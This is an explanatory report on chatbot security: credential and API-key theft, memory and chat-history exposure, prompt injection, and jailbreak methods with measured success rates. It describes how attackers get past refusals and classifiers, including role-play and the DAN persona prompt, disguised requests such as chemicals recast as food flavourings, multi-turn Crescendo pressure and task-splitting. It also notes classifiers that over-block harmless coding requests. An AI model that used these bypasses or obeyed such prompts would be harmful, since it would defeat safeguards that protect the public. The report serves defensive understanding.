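# Security threats to general-purpose AI chatbots: jailbreaks, stolen credentials and API keys, and exposed chat history

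## What is a general-purpose chatbot, and why does free text widen its attack surface?

A general-purpose chatbot is a service with no fixed task, in which a person types any text to a large language model and reads its reply. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask them about cover letters, broken code, blood test results and disputes with landlords. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes a reply by predicting one token after another until the reply is complete.

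The Pew Research Center put the share of US adults who use chatbots at 49% in June 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can send something in or take something out. A chatbot has the attack surface of any large website, including a login page, servers and a database of customer records. It also has a text box that accepts any text and passes it to a program that acts on its content.

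### The route of one message

Suppose a tenant opens ChatGPT in a browser and asks how to answer an eviction notice. The browser holds the text of the message, the token that keeps the tenant logged in, and perhaps some saved passwords. Malicious software on the tenant's device can copy all of these before the message reaches OpenAI.

The service then has to work out whose account the message belongs to. When the tenant entered a password earlier, the server gave the browser a session token, a string that the browser stores and sends with each later request to show that the user has already signed in. At this step, a thief can take the account and everything it gives access to.

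Next the message reaches the provider's server, which checks the token and looks up the account. The server runs ordinary web software with ordinary faults. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, cites a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT that, without any clever prompting, leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

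The server now assembles the context window, the text the model is given when it writes a reply. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on tone, forbidden topics and available tools, usually comes first. It is followed by stored facts about the user, earlier turns of the conversation, attached files and any web pages the service has fetched, and then the tenant's new question. Anything in the window can in principle appear in the reply. The system prompt is worth stealing because some operators treat it as confidential, and because it shows an attacker which rules to work around.

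The model itself is also an asset to protect, because it learned far more in training than its provider wants it to reveal, including material that would help someone build a weapon. A user who extracts this withheld knowledge through the wording of a request has carried out a jailbreak, which requires no access to the server. Models can also reproduce pieces of their training text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which models revealed people's full names, addresses and phone numbers this way.

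After the model replies, the provider usually saves both sides of the exchange in the user's chat history, along with conversation titles and files. Many services also keep a memory, a set of facts about the user that they bring into later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT uses a built-in tool to write a memory entry when the user asks for one or when the system classes a detail as useful for later. The researchers found 2,050 entries in ChatGPT data donated by 80 people. Only 84 of these, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "save". Personal data, as European data protection law defines it, appeared in 28% of the entries, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI says in its documentation that the system does not proactively store sensitive details. An AI model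 did the labelling and agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time, so the shares are approximate.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports nearly the same result for donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with over 95% of memory entries created without a request. Both teams looked for requests by matching key phrases, so they would have missed unusually worded ones, but such misses are unlikely to overturn so large a majority. OpenAI has since moved further toward automatic memory with a background process, introduced in 2026, that builds the memory from many conversations at once. Stored memory helps a thief because a short list of facts about a person takes less work to read than two years of chat.

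Programs can reach the same model with an API key, which the tenant doesn't need to send a message. For example, a shop can rent a model from OpenAI for a chatbot on its website. The shop's program sends the key, a secret string, with every request, and OpenAI bills the key's owner. The key should stay on the shop's server. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of third-party chatbot plugins for websites, found one plugin that contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, exposing the site owner's key to anyone who looked. More than 130 sites were running it in August 2024. Four other plugins exposed the owner's system prompt in plain text.

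Passwords, session tokens and API keys fail in different ways, although all three are strings that grant access and news reports often call them all "credentials".

| | Password | Session token | API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what holds it | A person, or a browser's password store | The browser, after login | A program and its developer |
| When the service checks it | At login, often with a second factor such as a code on a phone | With every request, in place of the password | With every request, usually with no second factor |
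| What it opens | The whole account | The account, until the token expires or the service cancels it | The model, at the owner's expense, and usually not the chat history |
| How the owner shuts a thief out | Changes it | Signs out of all devices | Revokes the key and issues a new one |

The middle column surprises people because a code sent to a phone protects only the login, and a thief with a working session token doesn't need to log in. Changing the password may not help either, because only some services end open sessions when the password changes.

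### Instructions and data share one channel

Anyone who runs a bank's website would recognize much of the route above, but not the context window. The difference is easiest to see by comparison with an older problem called SQL injection. Many websites store their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In the 1990s, programmers often built these commands by pasting a visitor's input directly into them. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into the "name" field could then make the database run it, and sometimes return every record it held.

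The fix was the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately as the slot's value. The database parses the command before it handles the value, so nothing a visitor types can become a command.

A language model has no such slot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model doesn't distinguish between instructions and data in a prompt, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. The operator's rules, the tenant's question and the text of a fetched web page all arrive as one sequence. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the software to approve the candidate, a recruiter's system may treat that line as if it were the recruiter's own request.

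Providers try to restore the distinction between instructions and data by marking which parts of the window are data, training models to give the operator's instructions more weight, and running detectors over incoming text. These measures make attacks less likely to work. In David C's view, they impose a separation on a technology that does not have one, so prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security literature, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them.

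This argument is based on how the models work and includes no experiment. "May never" is also a forecast, and somebody could still design a model with two separate inputs. But the history of SQL injection is only slightly reassuring. That attack became rare, after a decade of breaches, because programmers adopted tools that enforced the separation, and no equivalent tools exist for language models. David C's practical advice is to accept that some attacks will succeed and to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can then do.

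That advice suits a system that sends emails or moves files, because its designer can remove those permissions. It helps less against jailbreaks, where the attacker wants the text of the reply, because a chatbot that cannot send text to its user has no purpose. Against jailbreaks, the operator has only the model's training and filters on its inputs and outputs.

### Inputs that nobody can list

A web form that asks for a date of birth can reject everything that is not a date. A century has about 36,500 days, and a tester could try them all in a few seconds. A short chat message of 20 tokens, drawn from a realistic vocabulary of 100,000, has 100,000 to the power of 20, or 10 to the power of 100, possible versions. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test, and real conversations run to thousands of tokens, in any language, with images and files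 attached.

So a provider can only test a sample of inputs and hope that the model behaves similarly on the rest. An attacker only has to find one wording outside the sample that works, which is easier. Lists of forbidden phrases fail for the same reason. David C warns against relying on them because anyone can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways.

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia and colleagues list 46 threats to language model systems in operation. They class 18 of these as malicious prompting, and the rest include poisoned data, overloaded services and hardware leaks. They judge that 42 of the 46 apply to chatbots. Of the 14 that apply only to chatbots, 13 require the attacker to go back and forth with the model over several turns. An attacker can do that only where the system passes on the user's text unaltered at each turn.

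### Chatbots, applications and agents

Moia and colleagues divide working systems by who decides what text the model gets. In a chatbot, the user writes to the model directly and is "in full control of what the LLM receives", which is the key fact for security. In an application with a built-in model, such as a shop that summarises customer reviews, the user never writes to the model. The application writes its own prompt based on the user's click or query, and processes the answer before showing it. An agent uses the model to plan and act over several steps. It can call tools, query databases and contact other services, and it keeps a memory of what it has done.

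An attacker who signs up as a user can send the model any text, as often as the service allows, which is why jailbreaks are above all a chatbot problem. But if only the user's own text reaches the model, an attacker who is not the user cannot plant instructions there. Moia and colleagues' September 2025 scheme defines a chatbot as having no tools or internet access, though it may consult a database.

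By that definition, ChatGPT is no longer a chatbot. Dash and colleagues list among its tools a Python interpreter, image generation, file search, automation and the memory tool already described. Today's chatbots also browse the web. The pages they fetch go into the context window with the user's question, and the user may never have seen them. The user therefore no longer controls all of the model's input, and that control was the plain chatbot's only protection against strangers. Du and colleagues make the related point that features such as memory add attack surface beyond the model's own weaknesses.

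People also widen the attack surface by connecting chatbots to their other software. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened a near-representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Among those who used one at work, 23.6% had given it access to another program, most often office software, a calendar or an email account. The figure for leisure use was 15.6%. These figures probably understate present use, because they are more than two years old and connecting such programs has become easier since.

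The same survey casts doubt on whether users ever had full control in a useful sense. About 39% of people who used chatbots at work and 35% of those who used them for leisure gave the chatbot text, documents or images they had not created. Someone who pastes in a supplier's contract has chosen to send it but has probably not checked it for hidden instructions. Moia and colleagues themselves list an attack in which the victim copies the malicious text into the chat by hand. The risk is greatest when a chatbot handles outsiders' text and can also reach the user's other programs, because the text might then control what those programs do. In Grosse and Ebert's sample, 12% of work users and 8.3% of leisure users had such a setup.

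### What people type into chatbots

A chatbot gives better answers to people who explain their situation, so they explain it, and their chat history fills with personal details that no form would request. A tax form, for example, has fields for a name and an income but not for the reason a marriage ended.

Most people say they are careful about sharing sensitive information with chatbots. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 28.8% of work users said they never used a chatbot with such information, and another 22.3% said they always edited it out. But 18.8% said they never edited their messages at work, and 25.8% never did so at leisure. More than 92% of work users said they had never typed in a password, a bank account number or a passport number. About 28% of respondents had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, though few of them would have thought of this as an attack.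 They did it for fun, to test the chatbot's limits or because they wanted the information.

Larger numbers of people share confidential work information with AI tools. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit organisation, and the company CybSafe reported in September 2025 that 43% of respondents admitted sharing sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. They shared internal documents most often, followed by client data and financial data. The poll covered 6,500 people in seven countries, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a larger 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 58% regularly used AI tools for work, mostly free public ones, and 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. The 43% and 44% figures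 are close, but the polls asked different questions. Employers cannot protect data shared without their knowledge because they do not know where it has gone.

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) found that a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in this finding.

Surveys can miss sensitive data that people don't realize they have shared, as Grosse and Ebert acknowledge. For example, a person who asks a chatbot what to do about depression may not think of the question as sharing medical data. Several teams have therefore asked users to donate their conversations.

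The largest of these studies, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model sorted 1,242,109 user messages into categories and found personal information in 34.5% of them. The median user first disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their history. Much of this information is mild and, like an exam timetable, would be of little use to a thief, although a burglar might use someone's location. Work and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, followed by habits and lifestyle (19%), mood and mental state (12%) and location (11%).

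*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied about 825,000 exchanges from 300 donors in the United States and Europe. It found that disclosure of personal data was rising. By mid-2025 most participants were revealing some, and the kinds of data they revealed had grown more varied. Each donor had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the finding may not apply to occasional users. Zaman and Garimella also found that disclosure is common, using different countries and a different labelling model, but the figure of about one message in three comes only from their study.

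Estimates of how often people share health data with chatbots depend heavily on the definition. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations from the same donation programme that Zaman and Garimella used. Zaman and Garimella classed only about 5% of flagged messages, or under 2% of all messages, as physical or mental health. Even if each of those messages came from a separate conversation, they would appear in only roughly one conversation in nine. Zaman and Hoque counted diet, exercise and sleep as health data, while Zaman and Garimella gave each message a single label and so missed health details in messages about work. Zaman and Hoque also rated 3.62% as high or extreme privacy risks, with details such as a stigmatised condition or a precise location, and this narrower figure is more useful for judging harm.

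*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a single mental health conversation exposed on average 33% of a user's personal profile on a strict measure and 41% on a looser one. The pattern held across all levels of distress.

Removing names does not make such records safe. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people stated their own demographic details, then asked a language model to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, but only 0.51 for age. Its errors were also systematic, as it mistook half of the women for men and identified nobody over 45. Someone who steals a chat history without names can still use it to narrow down who wrote it, but with a real chance of getting the person's demographics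 wrong.

Users also type in secrets that open other systems. Account credentials made up 1.87% of Zaman and Garimella's flagged messages, or about 8,000 messages, which is one in every 155 that the donors typed. Not all of these will be live passwords. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined a collection of real coding conversations, shows how much a first count can shrink. A pattern search found 1,380 conversations containing what looked like a key. After the researchers removed placeholders and checked the rest by hand, 111 conversations contained real secrets. Users had supplied the secret in 84 of them, with 34 distinct keys in all, and some of the keys still worked when the researchers wrote up their results.

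An API key pasted into a chat is harder to remove than one in a conventional program, which confines its secrets to a dedicated store and a few trusted processes. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) traces a pasted key through a system with tools. The conversation record keeps a copy, and so may the search index, the log of the model's actions, messages to other agents and the visible reply. Engineers built those components to store and retrieve text. A user who deletes the message can't know how many copies remain, and revoking the key is the only dependable remedy.

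## How do jailbreaks get past a chatbot's refusals?

A chatbot can have three layers of protection against requests that its provider does not want answered. The provider trains the model to refuse them, the operator adds instructions in the system prompt, and separate programs called classifiers read the conversation and block harmful exchanges. A jailbreak has to defeat every layer that covers its topic.

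### Training, instructions and classifiers

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Providers therefore train it further on examples of how an assistant should respond, including refusals. This training makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests but does not guarantee it. The examples cover only a small part of what people can type, so the model may be less likely to refuse a harmful request that looks unlike them.

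Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes fail to do so even without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests in seven languages when tested without a system prompt or classifiers. In one failure, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

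The system prompt closes most of this gap. On Claude's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the share of harmless responses rose to 99.53%. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that the model handled appropriately rose from 60% to 94%. But the user's message is in the same context window as the system prompt and may outweigh it. A developer who uses the model through the API can also leave out the provider's instructions or write different ones.

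A classifier is a smaller model that a provider trains to recognise harmful content. It does not write the reply, so an argument that gets the chatbot to comply may have no effect on it. Anthropic screens for hacking requests in two stages. First, a probe that uses little compute checks all traffic by reading the numbers that the chatbot computes internally as it processes text. Suspicious exchanges then go to a second model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. If it blocks an exchange, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's interfaces.

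Classifiers can misread disguised text, and each covers only the topics its provider chose. For example, Anthropic excludes scams that involve no malware from the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Classifiers also distinguish two of Anthropic's products. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

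### The weakness behind each kind of attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using four kinds of automated attack. When an attack had to be written, an uncensored model wrote it. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the reply as harmful.

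| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One prompt, rewritten after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Search through many branching prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The figures for rewriting after each refusal come from incomplete runs, which for Fable 5 covered only about half of the 55 subcategories.

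**Role-play and pretence.** Whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and why, and a chatbot cannot check either. An attacker can pose as a novelist writing a violent scene or a compliance officer modelling fraud. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, tested this on 17 consumer products, with results as of November 2024. Requests framed as a story succeeded in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts, depending on the goal. A famous prompt known as DAN ("do anything now"), which tells the chatbot to adopt a persona without rules, succeeded in at most 9.2%. Providers had apparently trained against its wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

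Newer models resist pretence far better, but the improvement has not been steady. The success rate of one-message persuasion rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on its successor. Franco used a newer attacking model for the second measurement, which may explain part of the rise. Anthropic's own reviewers also found the 5.1 model somewhat more likely to accept requests framed as, for example, a historical exercise.

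**Disguised or encoded requests.** A model that has learned ciphers, programming languages and dozens of human languages can understand requests written in forms that its refusal training barely covered. Simple disguises now rarely work on the strongest models. Out of 46,956 attempts with fixed disguises, Franco confirmed 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5.

Disguising a request still helps when combined with other techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, catalogued 67 techniques, 17 of which change the form of a request, and combined these disguises with stories, false authority and invented examples of earlier compliance. Anthropic describes testers who got past its first classifiers by scattering a harmful question through computer code for the model to reassemble, or by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings.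 Such disguises can also make the model's answers worse. With some of them, its score on PhD-level science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied by technique, so an attacker might find one that does less damage.

**Pressure over several turns.** A chatbot's earlier replies stay in its context window and influence later ones, so an attacker can lead it in small steps to an answer it would not have given if asked directly. In the Crescendo method, the attacker starts with a general question and keeps building on the chatbot's own answers. Unit 42 found that two multi-turn methods succeeded in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts on safety-related goals, against 20.7% to 28.3% for single messages. The comparison favours the multi-turn methods because the testers picked the two they had seen work best and compared them with a broad mix of single-turn methods, one of which, storytelling,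 did better than both.

An attacker can also divide a task among separate conversations, so that no single one reveals the aim. Trajectory Labs, a testing company working for Anthropic, tried this on Fable 5.1 by asking for fixes, worked examples and small utilities that the rules allow. In four sessions the testers got a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but each time a weaker model had supplied the decisive parts. When they stated the goal openly, the safeguards blocked them. OpenAI reports that it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model.

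**Automated search by another model.** A second model can use a chatbot's refusals to write better jailbreak attempts. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how long replies took and inferred from the timing that Bing Chat and Google's Bard scanned text for forbidden keywords while generating it. They then trained a model on known jailbreaks to write new ones. Its prompts succeeded in 21.58% of queries, compared with 7.33% for existing prompts, and produced the first reported jailbreaks of Bard and Bing Chat.

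Current tools work on several candidate prompts at once, score the replies and drop the prompts that do poorly. They tend to succeed early. According to Franco, 247 of the 477 successes that the search tool logged against Fable 5 came at the first step. Stronger defences need longer searches, and in February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute announced an automated method that finds jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

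**Optimisation against model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Some developers publish them. Anyone who has the weights can calculate how a small change to the prompt alters the probability of a compliant answer. They can then adjust a string of characters in the prompt step by step until the model complies. The string may look like gibberish to a person.

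Someone with the weights can also take the more direct approach of editing the model until it stops refusing. All the attacking models in Franco's study were open-weight models altered in this way. The weights of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, so the main danger to them from other models' published weights is that attackers get a capable assistant that never refuses to write a jailbreak.

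### What repetition does to a small probability

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, about 63% in 1,000 and about 95% in 3,000. So a defence that blocks 99.9% of attempts will probably fail against someone who can run a script overnight. Cutting the chance per try to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same overall chance of success.

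The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p stays the same, and neither is quite true. Some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one always succeeds and the other 999 never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. But an attacker who picks one of these requests at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance. Whenever difficulty varies, using the average p in the formula overstates the average chance of success.

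*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that support this, with up to about 10,000 tries per prompt on open-weight models of intermediate size. Most prompts eventually succeeded, but some did not. The success rate did not follow the fixed power law that earlier work had suggested, so predicting the result of 10,000 tries from the first hundred is risky. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks the assumption in the opposite direction, because p then rises over successive attempts.

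Rate limits leave the formula alone and stretch out the time. At 50 tries a day, 1,000 tries take 20 days. Account bans change the sum itself. Suppose the provider notices each failed try with probability d and closes the account when it does. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 0.1% and d = 5%, that comes to about 2%, however patient the attacker is. To get back to 63%, the attacker would need about 50 accounts. Bans are therefore less effective when new accounts are easy to get, such as when signing up takes only an email address.

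Providers use such measures. Deng and colleagues left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their first round of tests partly because it suspended accounts after repeated failures. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. That should lower p for people who keep trying, but only once OpenAI has flagged them.

### Why success rates from different graders do not compare

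Researchers use different standards to decide whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. Deng and colleagues counted any attempt to answer a forbidden question, whether or not the answer was correct. Timm and colleagues required the reply to be compliant and relevant and to contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist, so the same reply could count as a success in one study but not in the other.

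AI graders also disagree when they have the same instructions. Franco's five judges read the same 6,840 replies, and GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them as harmful while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% as harmful. The model that looked weakest depended on how many judges had to call an attack successful. When one vote was enough, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1 (10.39% against 9.91%). When all five had to agree, attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 4.8 (4.11% against 1.37%). Fable 5 was the most robust at every threshold, so its first place is more reliable than any of the percentages.

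It is hard to judge whether a jailbreak worked, partly because a reply can open with a refusal and then supply what the attacker wanted. In a small sample reviewed by hand, about a fifth of the successful jailbreaks began with refusing, defensive or educational language. A grader who reads only the opening would wrongly mark these as failures.

Graders also miss successful jailbreaks in other ways. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels on 600 replies. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so their counts are probably too low. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grader was itself a model with refusal training, and it declined to grade 240 of 8,003 replies. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. *Breaking the Assumptions*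 (2026), by contrast, warns that existing grading methods overstate how well jailbreaks work. For that study, three people checked a sample of the automated labels.

Measured success rates also depend on whether empty replies are counted. In Franco's study, Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which can't count as harmful, to almost half of the persuasion and tree-search attempts. Among the prompts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.74%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.13%). Refusing to reply does protect the public, but empty replies show little about how the model behaves when it answers.

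Even two editions of one benchmark may not be comparable. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap in the previous edition was 19.8 points. The benchmark's developers warn against reading the smaller gap as progress, because they changed the models, requests, attacks and graders. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because clumsily disguising a request makes it look more suspicious.

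### How much work a jailbreak takes in 2026

Testers of well-defended systems often measure effort instead, as the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares such a jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information. Davies leads the UK AI Security Institute team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, and by December 2025 the team had broken every leading system it tested.

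Jailbreaking had become much harder, though. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold difference. The time varied widely by topic, from about 5 hours for misuse of biology to 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies credits engineering effort for the gains. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably safer.

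The institute has continued to get past refusals in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, says the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. These testers can have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave them access to unreleased safeguards, model versions with guardrails removed and its safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off some enforcement. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer.

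In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations from their catalogue and 500 more chosen by an experienced tester on requests about weapons of mass destruction, explosives and hacking. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. Hand-picking raised the number of universal jailbreaks from 63 to 385 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and from 18 to 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

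Anthropic's models have also faced long campaigns. SC Media reports on a public bounty for breaking Fable 5, and the company's system card for Fable 5.1 describes Trajectory Labs' work.

| Target | Tester | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Timm and colleagues | 1,000 random combinations | Works on over 75% of requests in a field | 63, at about $58 each |
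| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Timm and colleagues | 1,000 random combinations | Same | 18, at about $278 each |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Timm and colleagues | 1,000 random and 500 hand-picked combinations | Same | None |
| Fable 5 | Public bounty, from SC Media | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | A universal jailbreak | None, but two for single tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs, from Anthropic | Over 6,500 requests and 74 hours | A working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | None |
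| Newest ChatGPT in May 2026 | AI Security Institute, from The Star | About six hours | Hacking tips | Achieved |

The table shows a wide gap between providers, and an attacker can choose the weakest. A result of "none" does not rule out jailbreaks, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which work best on strong models. The security firm Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI patched those jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected to find similar ones with further testing.

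The clean results for Fable 5 also cover only the most dangerous topics, where Anthropic has concentrated its classifiers. Franco got 620 harmful replies from the same model across ten broader categories. Misinformation was its weakest area, with a 21.7% success rate for attacks that combined persuasion and tree search. The rate for cybersecurity was only 0.28%.

OpenAI and Anthropic report that their newer models resist jailbreaks better than their older ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic let an automated attacker make up to 400 moves and go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 56.6% of tests against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5, according to SC Media. Both companies wrote their own tests, and many of Anthropic's tasks were simple, but each company compared its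 models on the same test and found a large change.

### What classifiers achieve and what they cost

Classifiers are probably a large part of why the best systems resist jailbreaks. Anthropic found that the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an independent comparison of other tools, found a similar effect. Fluently written attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no added defence, but only 3% of the time when a second model acted as a guard. Five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference.

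Adding a layer of defense helps only if it catches attacks the other layers miss. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if both miss the same attacks. Anthropic says its internal probe and external classifier catch different things, which is a good reason to run both.

The first version needed 23.7% more computing and wrongly refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Its successor compares each reply with the question that prompted it, so an answer about food flavourings that looks harmless on its own is now checked against its question. On its own, this change cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. Running the lightweight probe first, and the larger classifier only on what the probe flags, cut the total computing overhead to about 1%. In a month of real traffic, the new system refused 0.05%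 of harmless requests. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

Those figures cover the dangers that the classifiers originally targeted, chiefly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Hacking is harder to police because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic therefore sets its hacking classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure includes justified blocks and counts sessions rather than single requests, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05%.

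Fixing a jailbreak can make a chatbot block harmless requests more often. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same things. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. By September, it had reduced these false alarms for Fable 5.1 and decided to let every user search source code for flaws.

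## What sensitive information can a jailbreak extract?

Writers on chatbot security use "sensitive information" to mean two things. One is dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen or exploit a software flaw, which the model learned from papers, textbooks and code. The harm depends on what the reader does with it. The other is private or proprietary data, such as someone's phone number, a company's contract or an operator's system prompt, which can cause harm as soon as the wrong person reads it.

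A jailbreak's success rate at eliciting harmful content is a poor guide to its success rate at extracting private data. The tests described so far mostly concern dangerous knowledge and other harmful content, which a model can put in many different words. Private data has to be recalled exactly, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless to an attacker, and language models are unreliable at exact recall unless the text is in the context window. The defences also differ. Anthropic aims its strongest classifiers at weapons and hacking, while protecting private data depends more on refusal training, filters against copied text and, above all, keeping the data away from the model.

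### Where private data sits

Du and colleagues sort the risks by whether data reaches a model in its original training, in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised collection) or in the prompt. Four places matter for an attacker who can only type messages to the chatbot.

| Place | What it may hold | What a jailbreak has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fragments of web pages and books, and company records in some fine-tuned models | Make the model reproduce text from its training |
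| System prompt | The operator's rules, names of tools, sometimes a password that should not be there | Make the model repeat its instructions |
| Files and retrieved text in the context window | Documents the operator attached, search results | Make the model repeat the documents |
| Stores the model can query | Knowledge bases, customer records, email | Make the model run a search and repeat what comes back |

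A jailbreak changes what the model writes but doesn't give it access to new data. Chat histories are stored in the provider's database, and the service should load only those belonging to the logged-in account. If the service never loads other users' chats and the provider did not train the model on them, a jailbreak can't extract them. The same is true of users' passwords and the API key that a business's server uses to call the model. A jailbroken chatbot may still answer a request for this information, but the answer will be made up.

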